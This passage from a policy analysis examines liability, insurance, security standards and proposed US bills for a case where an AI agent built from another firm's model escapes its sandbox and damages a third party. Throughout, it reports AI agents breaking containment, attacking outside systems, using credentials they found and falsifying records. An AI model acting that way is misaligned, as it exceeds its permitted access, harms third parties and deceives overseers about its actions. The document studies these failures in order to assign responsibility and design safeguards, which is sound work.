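Several of the proposals would restrict such terms. According to the findings in the Institute's product bill, developers routinely use contracts to pass liability to firms with little ability to test or safeguard a model. Both of the Institute's bills would void any promise by a downstream firm to indemnify a frontier developer against liability under them. The product bill would also void terms that limit claims under it, which might include D's cap on a contribution claim if the bill covered D. The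 AI LEAD Act would bar developers from "unreasonably" limiting their liability in contracts with deployers, leaving courts to decide whether a cap of one year's fees is reasonable.

A complete ban on indemnities would go too far, because an indemnity can give the responsibility to the firm best able to prevent the harm. For example, C might sensibly agree to cover D if C disabled D's firewall. The Institute's bills allow this because they ban only indemnities that protect frontier developers. Arnold would likewise let developers volunteer to protect their users. A ban would also not stop a developer from charging higher fees to cover its expected liability, but the higher fees would at least spread the cost over all its customers instead of leaving it with the one whose agent escaped.

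### Insurance

An indemnity from C or a judgment against it is worth only what C and its insurer can pay. Suppose C has $1 million in assets and a $5 million liability policy. If the law held only C responsible, F could collect up to $6 million, or up to $1 million if the policy excluded harm from AI.

Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in general business liability policies from January 2026. The insurer W. R. Berkley drafted a broader exclusion in 2025 for policies that cover company directors and professional errors. It applies to claims arising from the use, development or deployment of AI "by any person or entity".

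Cyber policies have no standard form, and an insurer could dispute C's claim even if the policy has no AI exclusion. They typically cover a business when someone breaks into its systems, and often cover harm to others caused by a failure of its security. C's insurer might argue that nobody broke into C and that the policy was never meant to cover what C's own software did. C would answer that a sandbox is a security measure and that it failed.

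Wording as broad as Berkley's would be even more damaging in F's own cyber policy. F did not use the agent, but the intrusion still arose from someone's use of AI, so the insurer might refuse to pay for investigators or rebuilt servers. An exclusion limited to the policyholder's own AI would avoid this, so F should check whose use of AI its policy excludes. If F's insurer does pay, it normally takes over F's claim and can sue the five firms, which would still have to divide the loss.

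Private insurance may not be enough to cover the largest losses. The Future of Life Institute's *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026) argues that one failure could cause more harm than any victim, deployer or insurer could absorb. But the ARCH Act, which it promotes, does not require developers to carry insurance or set money aside. Even under strict liability, a developer with $5 billion in assets that caused $50 billion in harm could pay for at most a tenth of it. Because of this problem, nuclear operators must carry insurance and pay into a common pool.

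## Setting security standards for each part and for the joins between them

Most of F's possible claims depend on what a careful firm would have done, but courts and insurers have little to measure a sandbox against. Technical standards, which are published specifications for building, testing or running something, could give them a benchmark. A government agency, an official standards body or a group of companies may write them. Existing AI security standards mostly deal with one firm's work at a time. They cover the joins, where one firm's part meets another's, much less well, although containment can fail there too.

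### What a standard does in law

A firm that ignores a voluntary standard breaks no law. The standard becomes binding when a statute, regulator or customer requires it. For example, the US Defense Department requires contractors that hold certain sensitive information to follow a security standard from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). The law firm Crowell & Moring notes that the department has often done this, and expects it to consider NIST's AI guidance when it writes a new AI security requirement. If C worked for the department, that requirement might give it a contractual duty to contain its agent, but F would not be a party to the contract.

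In the EU, following a standard can create a **presumption of compliance** with the law once the European Commission has published the standard's reference in the EU's Official Journal. In January 2025 the Commission did this for EN 18031, a set of cybersecurity standards for internet-connected radio equipment, but it withheld the presumption from products that let users skip setting a password. Article 40 of the AI Act gives future AI standards the same effect. The presumption would help a firm dealing with a regulator, but it would not stop a victim from claiming damages.

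American courts can treat a voluntary standard as evidence of reasonable care. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) argues that voluntary AI standards already have legal force for this reason. F could cite a standard that C ignored, and C could cite one that it followed. Neither argument would settle the case, since the tug owners in *The T.J. Hooper* lost even though they had followed industry custom.

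A few statutes offer protection from suit. Ohio's Data Protection Act of 2018 gives a business a defence to a claim that poor security caused a data breach if it can show that its security programme reasonably conformed to a recognised framework, such as NIST's. The defence covers personal and similar information that the business itself held, so it might protect F against claims by its own customers, but it would not protect C against a claim by F.

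### Who the existing standards cover

The most complete AI security standard is *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), from the European standards body ETSI. It divides duties among developers, system operators and the "data custodians" who control the data. It uses "shall" for requirements and "should" for recommendations.

ETSI's standard counts B as a developer because its definition includes anyone who adapts a model. This gives B duties that the AI Act does not, since B's fine-tuning falls far below the Act's computing threshold. A and B must test what they release, and if they cannot fix a security threat, they must tell operators about it. C is an operator, and probably also a developer because it built the agent. C must log the system's actions, limit the agent's permissions on other systems to what the task needs, and justify in writing any use of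 a poorly documented model.

The standard gives D no role of its own. C must investigate an outside provider before using it, but the standard only recommends that C's cloud contract support compliance. It does not mention E. The standard's main purpose is to protect AI systems from attackers. Its rules on permissions and logging help with containment, but it has no test for whether an agent can get out.

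Compliance so far gives C no presumption under EU law either. Estonia's standards body, EVS, lists no directive or regulation attached to the standard in its entry for the national version, *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025). The standards meant to support the AI Act come mainly from two other European bodies, CEN and CENELEC. These standards have run late, and the first, on quality management, reached public consultation only in October 2025. They concern high-risk systems, so they would not cover C's software agent.

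In the United States, NIST is writing control overlays, which adapt security measures from its general catalogue to one kind of system. NIST's *Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems Concept Paper and Slack Channel* lists overlays for generative AI, predictive AI, single agents, groups of agents and AI developers. The two on agents matter most for C, but NIST began with predictive AI. In January, NIST's *Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems* (2026) was still an annotated outline for that overlay.

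American agencies moved faster after the summer's incidents. In October, NIST, the NSA and CISA published *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026). The NSA is the main federal agency for signals intelligence, and CISA is the main one for civilian cybersecurity. "Super intelligence" is now the US government's preferred term for advanced AI. Johnson's *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems* (2026) describes the document as the most detailed federal guidance so far on securing sandboxes during model tests.

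The ten practices are voluntary. They include giving agents access only to what a task needs, routing any network traffic through a monitored gateway, and discarding each machine after one use. Firms should also assume that agents will frequently find and exploit mistakes in a system's settings. If C ran its agent after October 2026, F could cite that advice to show that an escape was foreseeable. C could reply that the practices are primarily for firms that train or evaluate highly capable agents and only "may" apply to deployers.

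The agencies define a "control incident" more broadly than a containment failure, to include breaches of implicit policies as well as technical limits. AISI's agents had permission to go online but attacked outsiders, which would probably count as a control incident. The agencies also ask firms to set criteria for near-misses, which would include an attempted breach that the sandbox stopped.

Work on agents' identities is at an earlier stage. *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026) is the second post in a NIST series on how agents identify themselves and obtain permissions. Kervin (2026), in *U of T and Vector researchers create AI agent containment guidelines*, reported on 4 December that new Canadian federal recommendations cover how to restrict agents' access and limit the damage if something goes wrong.

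Cloud companies divide security duties with their customers by contract. Amazon Web Services calls its own part security "of" the cloud and the customer's part security "in" the cloud. For an ordinary virtual machine, the customer's part includes the operating system, the programs and the firewall settings. This division suits threats from outside, but it assigns duties less clearly when a program that the customer runs on purpose attacks the boundary meant to contain it, because each side controls part of that boundary.

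NIST's *Workshop Report on Rolling Next-Generation Secure Hardware into Standards* (2026) sets out hardware security priorities from a January meeting. They include traceable components and *attestation*, in which a machine produces cryptographic proof of the software and firmware it is running.

| Standard or terms | Latest known status | Layers | Firms with duties in the five-firm case |
|---|---|---|---|
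| ETSI baseline standard | Adopted 8 December 2025; national versions due by 30 September 2026 | Model, fine-tuning, prompts and harness | A, B and C; D only through its contract with C |
| NIST control overlays | Outline of the predictive AI overlay, January 2026 | Planned: models, agents and groups of agents | A, B and C, if they choose to use them |
| US key practices | Published October 2026; voluntary | Harness, sandbox and network | C, if the practices apply to it |
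| NIST agent identity work | Blog series; second post 27 October 2026 | Agents' credentials | None yet |
| CEN and CENELEC standards for the AI Act | Drafts; the two bodies aimed to finish the main ones by late 2026 | Whole high-risk systems | None, because C's agent is not high-risk |
| Cloud companies' terms | In force as contracts | Virtual machine | C and D |
| NIST hardware security work | Workshop report, September 2026 | Hardware | None yet |

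### Where failures fall between standards

Suppose C tests its sandbox thoroughly and six months later switches to a much more capable model. Somebody should check whether the virtual machine can still contain it. ETSI requires developers and operators to reconsider security risks when they change a setting, and recommends that developers treat a major update as a new version and test it again. But C knows the model while D knows the isolation software, and no standard requires them to share what they know.

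D may also not know what C is testing. In 2017, Microsoft stopped requiring customers to seek approval before testing the security of their own systems on its cloud. That made sense when a human tester could be trusted to stay on the agreed target. If D doesn't know that a hacking agent is at work, it may dismiss odd traffic as normal or cut off a harmless experiment. C may not want to reveal its research, but D needs to know only when the test will run, what it may reach and whom to call.

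Credentials pose a harder problem because the firm that knows about the misuse often cannot stop it. Saul (2026), who runs a customer incident response team at Amazon's cloud business, advises firms to catalogue in advance the accounts and keys their software uses. C could then quickly cancel its own agent's keys. But the catalogue would not include keys the agent found elsewhere, as OpenAI's agents did in July. Only the owner of those keys or the service that issued them can cancel them, and C's logs may hold the only evidence that the agent has them.

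Several firms can stop the agent, though not equally well. C can end the program, D can suspend the virtual machine and E can cut the power. A and B can do nothing once the agent is running on C's copy of the model. D may hesitate because shutting down a paying customer could breach its contract. New products might help. Blycha and colleagues describe a platform, launched by Nvidia in September 2026, that can use separate hardware to quarantine an escaping agent. The firms would still have to agree on who may use it.

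The decision to restart a project matters as much as the decision to stop it. OpenAI resumed its tests on 7 July, the day before agents escaped again. Johnson reports that, under the October guidance, senior executives should be involved in decisions to pause or restart a project, after someone has told them the risks.

Outsiders are the least protected. ETSI recommends that developers and operators support "affected entities" after an incident, but the contracts meant to set out that process are with end-users, and F is not an end-user. Under the American practices, firms should create a channel for reports from affected third parties and coordinate with them. Parnes (2026), in *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, argues that the guidance still leaves victims dangerously exposed. The practices are all voluntary, so they give F no right to an answer.

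Requirements for these joins could be short. The time limits in the drafts below are only illustrative.

| Join | Draft requirement |
|---|---|
| Model suppliers and deployer (A, B, C) | A and B must publish known failures with each release, along with an address for reports. C must report any escape to both. |
| Model and virtual machine (C, D) | Before C runs a more capable model, it must test the sandbox again. D must state in writing what its isolation is designed to withstand. |
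| Deployer and host (C, D) | Before a hacking test, C must tell D the dates, the machines, the permitted network connections and the name of a person on call. D must keep this confidential. |
| Credentials (C and the issuer) | C must tell the issuer at once if its agent obtains a credential without permission. The issuer must cancel it within an hour. |
| Stopping and restarting (C, D) | C and D must each be able to stop the agent without the other's help, and must practise this every three months. D owes C nothing for stopping an agent in good faith. A named executive at C must approve any restart. |
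| Host and hardware (D, E) | E must give D a signed record of the machine's firmware at each start. D must keep it for six months. |
| Victim and chain (C, D, F) | D must pass F's report to C within an hour and preserve its own records. C must tell F what the agent reached and took. |

C and D could write most of their own duties into the contract they already have. A licence could carry a duty from A to B and C, but the firm that wrote the licence would enforce it. A regulator or legislature would have to impose the duties that benefit F.

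### Records that show who did what

Duties at the joins are of little use if nobody can tell afterwards whether the firms performed them. Four kinds of record would help.

A **signed log** is a list of events that resists later alteration. The software computes a *hash* for each entry, a short code calculated from the entry and the previous entry's hash, so changing one entry changes its hash and every later one. A separate service signs the latest hash with a key that the agent cannot use. This would address the falsified records that METR found in July, provided that something other than the agent wrote the entries, because a signature proves only that an entry has not changed since the signing, not that it was true.

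An **agent identifier** gives each agent its own credential, so that a log shows which agent took each action. In July, many of OpenAI's agents shared a credential for the package service. Blycha and colleagues point out that current identification systems can show that an agent exists and had technical permission to act, but not who is legally responsible for it.

A **list of components** records which model, harness, machine image and firmware were used. ETSI requires developers to publish hashes of model components that they supply to others. If the weights on C's machine did not match A's hash, A could show that somebody had modified its model. The mismatch alone would not show who had modified it, or whether the change had contributed to the escape.

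**Provenance** links these records by tracing each action back to the instruction, the model and the firm behind it. *Responsible Agentic AI Requires Explicit Provenance* (Hu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) argues that nobody can assign responsibility for harm an agent causes without provenance. In the paper's example, every add-on passes its own safety review but the combination breaks the rules, and no record shows how the parts produced the result. Separate audits of A's model and D's isolation software could miss a dangerous combination in the same way.

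Hu and colleagues define a firm's causal contribution as

κ = Pr(harm as things were) − Pr(harm with that firm's decisions neutralised).

Suppose the chance of an intrusion was 6%. Undoing B's fine-tuning would have cut it to 2%, limiting C's retries would have cut it to 1%, and improving D's isolation would have cut it to 3%. So the contributions of B, C and D are 4, 5 and 3 percentage points. They add up to 12 points, twice the whole risk, because different fixes would have prevented some of the same intrusions.

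Responsibility is then divided in proportion to κ among the firms that could reasonably have foreseen the harm. If D could not have foreseen it, D bears no responsibility, and B and C divide it 4 to 5, or about 44% and 56%. A firm cannot escape responsibility by keeping poor records, because the test is what a reasonably informed firm in its position should have known.

The method does not give exact shares, because Hu and colleagues also assign some responsibility to institutions that could have closed the gap, such as standards bodies, and their conditions do not specify how much. If institutions take 10%, B's share falls to 40% and C's to 50%. They also accept that nobody can observe κ directly. An investigator would have to estimate it by replaying the agent's run and changing one part at a time, which requires the kind of records Hu and colleagues call for.

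Their claim that provenance is a necessary condition for responsibility is too strong. OpenAI and Hugging Face identified the source of the July intrusion by matching ordinary records. Under joint and several liability, F could collect its $10 million from C without anyone dividing the fault precisely. One of their legal examples also relies on a presumption of fault in the EU's AI Liability Directive, which never became law. Detailed provenance matters most for the later dispute over who finally pays, and for finding the flaw before it causes another escape.

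### What records cost and what they reveal

Storing text is cheap. Suppose C runs its agent 5,000 times and each run produces 100 megabytes of logs, or 500 gigabytes in all. At 2.3 cents per gigabyte a month, a typical price for cloud storage, keeping them for six months costs

500 × $0.023 × 6 = $69.

Copies of the machines cost much more. If C also saved a 50-gigabyte image after every run, six months of storage would cost

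250,000 × $0.023 × 6 = $34,500.

C could save images only after an alert, which would cut the bill but lose the evidence from any escape it failed to notice.

Reading the records costs more than storing them. According to Johnson, METR's president, Chris Painter, told Congress in October that leading AI companies rely almost entirely on other AI systems to monitor their models in test environments, because there is too much data for people to read. The October guidance cautions against relying only on AI for this. C would also have to pay staff to manage keys and keep its component lists current. For a small firm like B, this work could cost more than the fine-tuning itself.

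Complete logs are also sensitive. They can contain C's trade secrets, its customers' personal data and details of unrepaired software flaws. If the agent copied F's private code, C's logs may contain that code, and preserving them as evidence would mean keeping it. A detailed list of components could help an attacker who obtained it.

C can reduce the exposure by keeping the logs itself and sending only their hashes to D every hour. D would learn nothing about the contents, which fits its practice of not inspecting customers' work. If C later altered a log, it would no longer match the hash D holds. If C deleted one, D's hash would still show that it had existed, and a court could ask C to explain its absence. A neutral examiner could read the sensitive parts under a confidentiality order and report only what is relevant to the claim.

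Kierans and colleagues expect good documentation to reduce the liability of responsible developers. They cite the aviation standard DO-178C, which requires documentation and traceability throughout the life of an aircraft's software, and argue that it has helped innovation by reducing uncertainty about liability. C's lawyers might be more wary of keeping such logs, because they could be used to prove that C ignored a warning. That is a reason to make the records compulsory, since a firm with failures to hide has little reason to provide them voluntarily. Agents are also harder to document than aircraft software, because the same agent can behave differently each time it runs.

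### Objections to relying on standards

**These standards lag behind the technology.** ETSI published the first version of its standard in April 2025, but the deadline for national bodies to adopt the final version was the end of September 2026, after that summer's escapes. NIST held a workshop on AI incidents in May 2026 with more than 400 participants. In November, NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) still listed the division of responsibilities among developers, deployers and users as future work, although securing the joins between parts depends on it.

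The October practices came out less than three months after OpenAI's disclosure, which shows that agencies can respond more quickly. A rule to repeat the sandbox test for each more capable model will stay useful longer than a list of approved tools. A court can give an outdated standard little weight as evidence of reasonable care, but a statute that protects every firm following the standard could keep protecting careless firms. Ohio's law limits this problem by giving businesses a year to conform when a framework changes.

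**Checklists can displace judgement.** Kierans and colleagues cite research on Japan's nuclear industry, where critical safety problems persisted despite formal compliance before the Fukushima disaster of 2011. The July breach is a smaller example. OpenAI's staff responded to the June alert by advising that the test continue, so a checklist covering only whether they responded would have shown nothing wrong.

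Kierans and colleagues want firms to record the risks they accepted and why, so that an outsider can examine the decision as well as the procedure. Standards can also require continuing work instead of a single inspection. In June, NIST (2026) announced a mathematical proof, extending Kurt Gödel's logic to AI, in support of a security model based on continuous monitoring and updating. On that view, a certificate that C obtained before its first run would be weak evidence that its thousandth run was secure. Some routine checks are still useful. At Irregular, a simple test of whether the sandbox could reach the internet might have prevented several intrusions.

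**Large firms help write the rules.** The Coalition for Secure AI (2026), an industry group whose founding sponsors include Google, Microsoft, Amazon and OpenAI, has published an incident response framework with a section on the responsibilities of providers and customers. Those companies have an interest in how these responsibilities are divided. Six of the 25 works that ETSI's standard lists as useful background come wholly or partly from companies, including Google, Amazon and OpenAI. Large firms can also afford compliance work that might drive B out of business.

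But governments had a large part in ETSI's standard. techUK's *ETSI sets out new European standard to strengthen AI cyber security* traces it to a British government code of practice and to guidelines from British and American security agencies, and Digital Watch's *New ETSI standard defines cybersecurity rules for AI systems* reports that national standards bodies approved it. Excluding the large firms would also lose expertise, because few others know how their isolation software and harnesses work. A better safeguard would be to give committee seats to insurers, small suppliers and companies in F's position, and to publish the reasons whenever a committee turns a proposed duty into a recommendation. The rule on cloud contracts would be a good place to start, because its "should" leaves C free to sign whatever terms D offers.

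## Judging a proposed law against a system with five suppliers

C can ignore most security standards until a customer, a court or a legislature makes them binding. In the second half of 2026, members of Congress made several proposals on advanced AI, some in direct response to the summer's escapes. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), an issue of the newsletter Transformer, compares the three most developed proposals. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, require evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones.

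These powers are mainly aimed at the firm that trains a model. That firm would have been the right target in July, because OpenAI both trained the models and ran the agents. In the five-firm case, C was best placed to stop the agent but had not trained any model.

### Five questions to ask of any bill

1. Whom does it bind? The answer is in the definitions, not the title. A duty on "developers" may or may not cover a firm that only fine-tunes, and it seldom covers a firm that only runs an agent.
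2. What triggers it? The trigger may be computing power, revenue, a model's capabilities, a listed activity or actual harm. One bill can use several, so a firm may have to report an accident without having had any duty to prepare for one.
3. Does it cover models used only inside a firm? Most of the agents in the July breach ran on a model that OpenAI had never released.
4. Who must act in the first hours? An order to stop is useful only if the authority knows whose agent it is and that firm can still stop it.
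5. What happens when the layers belong to different firms or countries? A good bill makes each firm pass on what the next one needs to know, and settles who pays if one of them is abroad or bankrupt.

It is also worth checking which state laws a bill would override, because F may need them.

### Where the proposals stand

None of the five proposals considered here is close to becoming law. Representative Ted Lieu's AI Kill Switch Act dates from 23 July. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act was pending before the House Energy and Commerce Committee in September, according to LegiScan's bill-tracking page, *FRONTIER Act*. Trahan has since revised it, but Jay Obernolte, the Republican who co-led the original, had not formally joined the new version by 4 December.

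Senator Adam Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act on 3 December, according to Targeted News Service. The SAFE AI Act, from Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy, is still a discussion draft. Because Maloy is a Republican, the SAFE AI Act is the only bipartisan bill of the three that Hashim and colleagues compare.

The last proposal is a Senate draft that would impose a duty of care on AI developers. Its negotiators had published no text by 14 September, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). Hashim and colleagues leave it out of their count of serious bills.

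Committee approval would not guarantee a vote either. Saxena (2026) reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that eleven AI bills had cleared committee over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by 17 September. Like the AI LEAD Act, the bills already introduced will lapse in early January, and their sponsors will have to start again.

| Proposal | Trigger | Models used internally | Power in an emergency |
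|---|---|---|---|
| AI Kill Switch Act | The company's AI revenue and the cost of the model's computing | Left to an agency's rules | Homeland Security can order a shutdown |
| FRONTIER Act (July text) | More than 10<sup>26</sup> training operations; some duties also depend on revenue and spending | Partly covered | Commerce can suspend or restrict a model |
| MONITOR Act | Release of an advanced model | Not covered by the release licence itself | The government can block a dangerous model |
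| SAFE AI Act | Internal or external deployment of a frontier model | Covered | Commerce can order a halt |
| Senate duty-of-care draft | The most advanced capabilities | Undecided in public | The government can block a release |

### Running the five-firm case through each proposal

The kill switch bill would require companies to build a way to shut down their most powerful models. Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026) reports fines of up to $2 million a day for lacking a switch and $20 million a day for disobeying a shutdown order. Klonick puts the thresholds at $500 million in AI revenue and $100 million in computing for the model. CISA would write the detailed rules on companies, models and incidents.

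A's model probably costs too little. Suppose each chip performs 4 × 10<sup>14</sup> useful operations a second and rents for $2 an hour. Training with 3 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations then takes

(3 × 10<sup>25</sup>) ÷ (4 × 10<sup>14</sup> × 3,600) ≈ 21 million chip-hours,

or about $42 million. As computing gets cheaper, larger and larger models will fall below the same $100 million line.

Even if the bill covered A, a switch on A's servers would not stop C's copy of the model. If CISA's rules treated every downloaded copy as A's system, A could comply only by keeping its weights private. C and D can stop the agent, but the bill covers C only if C is itself a large AI company, and it does not seem to cover D for renting out a machine.

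The bill would also have done little in July. It took nine days to identify the agents, and until then Homeland Security would not have known whom to give an order to. OpenAI could have stopped its tests without an order if it had understood what the agents were doing.

**The FRONTIER Act** does better on reporting. The July text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which Trahan's revision may have changed, lists "loss of control" of a frontier model as a critical safety incident even if no one is killed or injured. California's law requires a death or injury, so the July breach would probably have been reportable under the federal bill, although California officials decided it was not reportable under theirs. *Congress Moves at Tech Pace*, a post on the forum LessWrong, gives the reporting deadline as 72 hours.

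The bill does not define "loss of control". If the term covers an agent that reaches the internet without permission but harms nobody, OpenAI might have had to report what its staff saw in May, six weeks before the break-in. Otherwise, the first report would have come after the damage.

Some duties also cover internal use. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026), large developers would have to report catastrophic risks from models they use only internally, and any violation could cost up to $1 million a day. *The FRONTIER Act Barely Creates Its Implementing Office*, another LessWrong post, says emergency orders could also cover internal models.

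But the Foundation for American Innovation's *The FRONTIER Act Is Congress's Best*, which supports the bill, explains that Commerce would step in only when a catastrophic risk is imminent. The bill uses the same thresholds as California's SB 53, including $1 billion in property damage, and counts intangible property, which should include data. Commerce would still have had to argue within hours that agents on Hugging Face's servers threatened harm on that scale.

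The proposed law's definition of "deploy" excludes giving a model to another firm mainly for development or evaluation. Anthropic's tests at Irregular would therefore not count as deployment. Duties that start with deployment would not apply to them, although an escape during the tests would still be an incident.

In the five-firm case, the July text binds nobody. A's model was trained with fewer than 10<sup>26</sup> operations, and the new regulator may raise that threshold but not lower it. If better methods let a firm train an equally dangerous model with less computing, the regulator could not extend the law to cover it.

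Suppose instead that A had used 2 × 10<sup>26</sup> operations. A would then have to publish a report on the model's risks when releasing it, and report any loss of control it learned of. Whether B had duties would be uncertain, as it is under SB 53, because the bill does not make clear whether A's computing counts towards B's total. If A's computing doesn't count, B would have no duties. C would have none in either case.

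**The MONITOR Act** would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model, and independent organisations would do the verification. For open-weight models, this has one advantage over the other proposals, because nobody can control every copy after release. A regulator could ask A how easily a stranger could remove the model's refusals, and deny a licence if the answer was unsatisfactory. The regulator would have to decide separately whether B's version needs its own licence. A requirement triggered by release would not have applied to OpenAI's unreleased model in July.

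**The SAFE AI Act** goes furthest. Hashim and colleagues report that it would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models against government standards before internal or external deployment. CAISI, the Commerce Department's centre for AI standards and testing, could limit how fast a company's models improve and require a specified level of human oversight. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026) also includes civil penalties and describes the federal rules as "a floor – not a ceiling" for the states.

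The draft would also make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties. Of all the proposed rules, this one comes closest to compensating F, a third party harmed by an act that nobody at the five firms intended. F loses under the hacking statute because it cannot prove intent, but under this rule the lack of intent would be part of its case.

How much the rule helps F depends on how it is drafted. A will argue that the model was B's by the time it did any harm. If the rule allows that defence, F could be left with a claim against B, which is bankrupt. The rule must also cover purely financial loss, or F will meet the same obstacle as in negligence. Finally, the rule must assign the burden of proving whether the act was unintended. If F has to prove that it was, A could suggest that C ordered the attack, and F could not show otherwise without C's logs. A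 better rule would presume that an intrusion was unintended unless the developer proves that a person directed it.

C would not face this liability unless designing a harness makes it a developer. If A paid the whole $10 million and could recover nothing from C, the result would be the same as channelling all liability to A, and C would have less reason to secure its sandbox.

Another weakness is that, although Commerce would get its power to order a halt almost immediately, most of the other measures would not start until 18 months after enactment. If the bill became law on 1 March 2027, that would be September 2028.

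The Senate draft would have developers design their products with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks. Stan, relaying a Reuters report, writes that the draft covers the most capable models, and that Reuters named Google, Anthropic and OpenAI as the American companies that have them. The government could block a release, and the company could challenge the decision in federal court. Ted Cruz, one of the three senators leading the talks, has described the concern as biological or nuclear threats, which are far more serious than a $10 million intrusion using a smaller model.

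The draft could even leave F worse off, because it would override state AI laws. It might displace California's AB 316, for example, which stops a defendant from blaming the AI's autonomy. F's ordinary negligence claim would probably survive, though much would depend on the draft's wording.

In the table, the entries for the last three proposals follow what sponsors and journalists have reported about them.

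| Proposal | A, developer | B, modifier | C, deployer | D, cloud company | E, hardware owner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Kill Switch Act | No; its model cost too little | No | Only if it is a large AI company | No | No |
| FRONTIER Act (July text) | No; below 10<sup>26</sup> | No, but perhaps if A were above the line | No | No | No |
| MONITOR Act | If its model counts as advanced | If a modified model needs its own licence | No sign of it | No sign of it | No sign of it |
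| SAFE AI Act | If its model counts as frontier | If the modified model counts as B's | Only if a harness makes it a developer | No sign of it | No sign of it |
| Senate duty-of-care draft | Probably not | Probably not | No sign of it | No sign of it | No sign of it |

The gap at C seems deliberate. PYMNTS's *Draft AI Legislation Seeks to Plot a Path Around Political Opposition* (2026) noted that the June draft, which developed into the FRONTIER Act, did not directly cover most deployers. Kelley's *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act* (2026) reported that in August, after the Hugging Face breach, Representative Suhas Subramanyam sought to add language on containing models to the act. That language would cover C only if it also changed whom the act binds.

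### Changing one fact at a time

**A is abroad.** Suppose A is a foreign company whose model is large enough to be covered by any of these bills, and it publishes the weights on a website outside the United States. The July FRONTIER text covers any developer "operating in interstate or foreign commerce", which might include A. But the government could not easily collect $1 million a day from a company with no American assets, and it could not place evaluators in A's offices without the consent of A or its government. Blocking the release would be just as hard.

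F would also have trouble suing A. In *J. McIntyre Machinery v. Nicastro* (2011), the Supreme Court held that New Jersey's courts had no jurisdiction over an English manufacturer whose machine had injured a worker there, because the company had not directed its business at the state. A could argue that releasing a file anyone in the world may download does not direct its business at any state either. F's claims against C and D would not change if both are American. If the developer is foreign, F and the regulator would therefore be left to pursue the firms that the federal bills mostly ignore.

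Congress could forbid American firms to run large, untested foreign models. That would put the duty on C, which an American regulator can inspect and fine. It would also cut off researchers and small businesses that rely on free foreign models, so a narrower rule might apply only to agents with access to outside systems.

**B is an individual.** A hobbyist who removes a model's refusals in an evening will never reach a revenue or spending threshold. The July FRONTIER text refers to an "entity" that trains a model, and a court might decide that the word excludes private persons, which would exempt B. If the court included them, B could owe the same daily penalty as OpenAI. Neither result is sensible. Either way, F would recover almost nothing from B and might never learn B's name.

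A law could more practically target the site where B posts the model and C, the firm that downloads it. It could require sites like Hugging Face to label models whose refusals somebody has removed, and require C to test any model it did not get directly from the developer.

Now suppose F buys the agent from C and runs it in its own data centre, where the agent escapes its sandbox and wrecks F's other systems. D and E are no longer involved. F is both the victim and the operator, so a duty to contain agents would bind F itself. F might also be unable to use the SAFE AI Act's liability rule, since a firm that chose to run the agent is hardly a third party.

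In other ways F is better off. It has its own logs, so it can prove what happened. It has a contract with C, though the contract may cap what C owes. C has also now supplied a product, which removes one of the obstacles to a product liability claim. But if the agent went on to attack G, one of F's customers, G would sue F first.

### What to regulate: the model, the company, the activity or the computing provider

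A rule about **models** can apply before any harm occurs, and it is the natural way to deal with open weights. MONITOR and SAFE take this approach, as does the Future of Life Institute's *AI Threat Prevention Act*, proposed on 4 December. So does Senator Mark Warner's Secure AI Development Act, which would create a framework for testing models before deployment, according to Tech Policy Press' *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026). But testing A's model reveals little about the agent that C builds from it, and a computing threshold misses fine-tuning that uses little computing power, like B's.

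Rules based on company size are easier to enforce because a regulator can read a firm's accounts. They can also cover every model a firm has, including those it never releases. The Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act* argues that tying coverage to research spending spares smaller innovators needless paperwork.

The July text does not quite do what that defence suggests. It defines a "large" frontier developer as one that has both spent at least $1 billion on AI development over three years and had more than $50 million in revenue. A laboratory that has spent $3 billion and earned $20 million therefore doesn't count as large, and doesn't have to publish a safety framework or undergo a yearly audit. A firm like this, with rich investors and few customers, may do most of its work on unreleased models. Congress could fix this by dropping the revenue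 condition for frameworks and audits.

An **activity** rule would bind anyone who does a specified dangerous thing, such as running agents on hacking tasks with the safeguards off. It would have covered OpenAI, Irregular and AISI, although they differ in size and only OpenAI had trained the models it was testing. It would also cover C if C's agent was doing that kind of work, regardless of where A was or who B was.

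It is hard to define the activity and to find the people doing it. Legitimate security testers attack systems every day with the owners' permission. A rule about hacking tests would not cover an office agent that ends up in a stranger's server. A broader rule could cover any agent able to act on outside systems, but it would apply to many ordinary businesses. It could impose only light duties, none of which C had: keeping logs, naming someone who can stop the agent, and telling the victim after an escape.

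The last target is the **computing provider**. There are far fewer cloud companies than customers, and D already holds C's account and payment details. In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a rule requiring American cloud companies to verify the identity of foreign customers and report those training large models that could help with malicious hacking. The reporting duty drew on an executive order that President Trump revoked a year later. *Governing Through the Cloud* describes wider roles these companies could play, such as keeping records, verifying what customers claim and sometimes acting as enforcers.

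A know-your-customer duty would speed up identification. If F's logs led to D, D could name C and call its emergency contact the same day. However, a rule limited to foreign customers would not cover an American C, and a rule triggered by heavy training would not notice it. Running a model takes about two operations per parameter for each token. If C's agent uses a 400-billion-parameter model for 5,000 runs of two million tokens each, it needs

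2 × (4 × 10<sup>11</sup>) × 10<sup>10</sup> = 8 × 10<sup>21</sup> operations,

which is 12,500 times less than a reporting threshold of 10<sup>26</sup>.

Knowing the customer may not be enough either. Even if Modal had known who its customer was in July, it might not have known that OpenAI's agents were using that customer's open application. The customer would also have to identify its own users, at least when it lets them run code.

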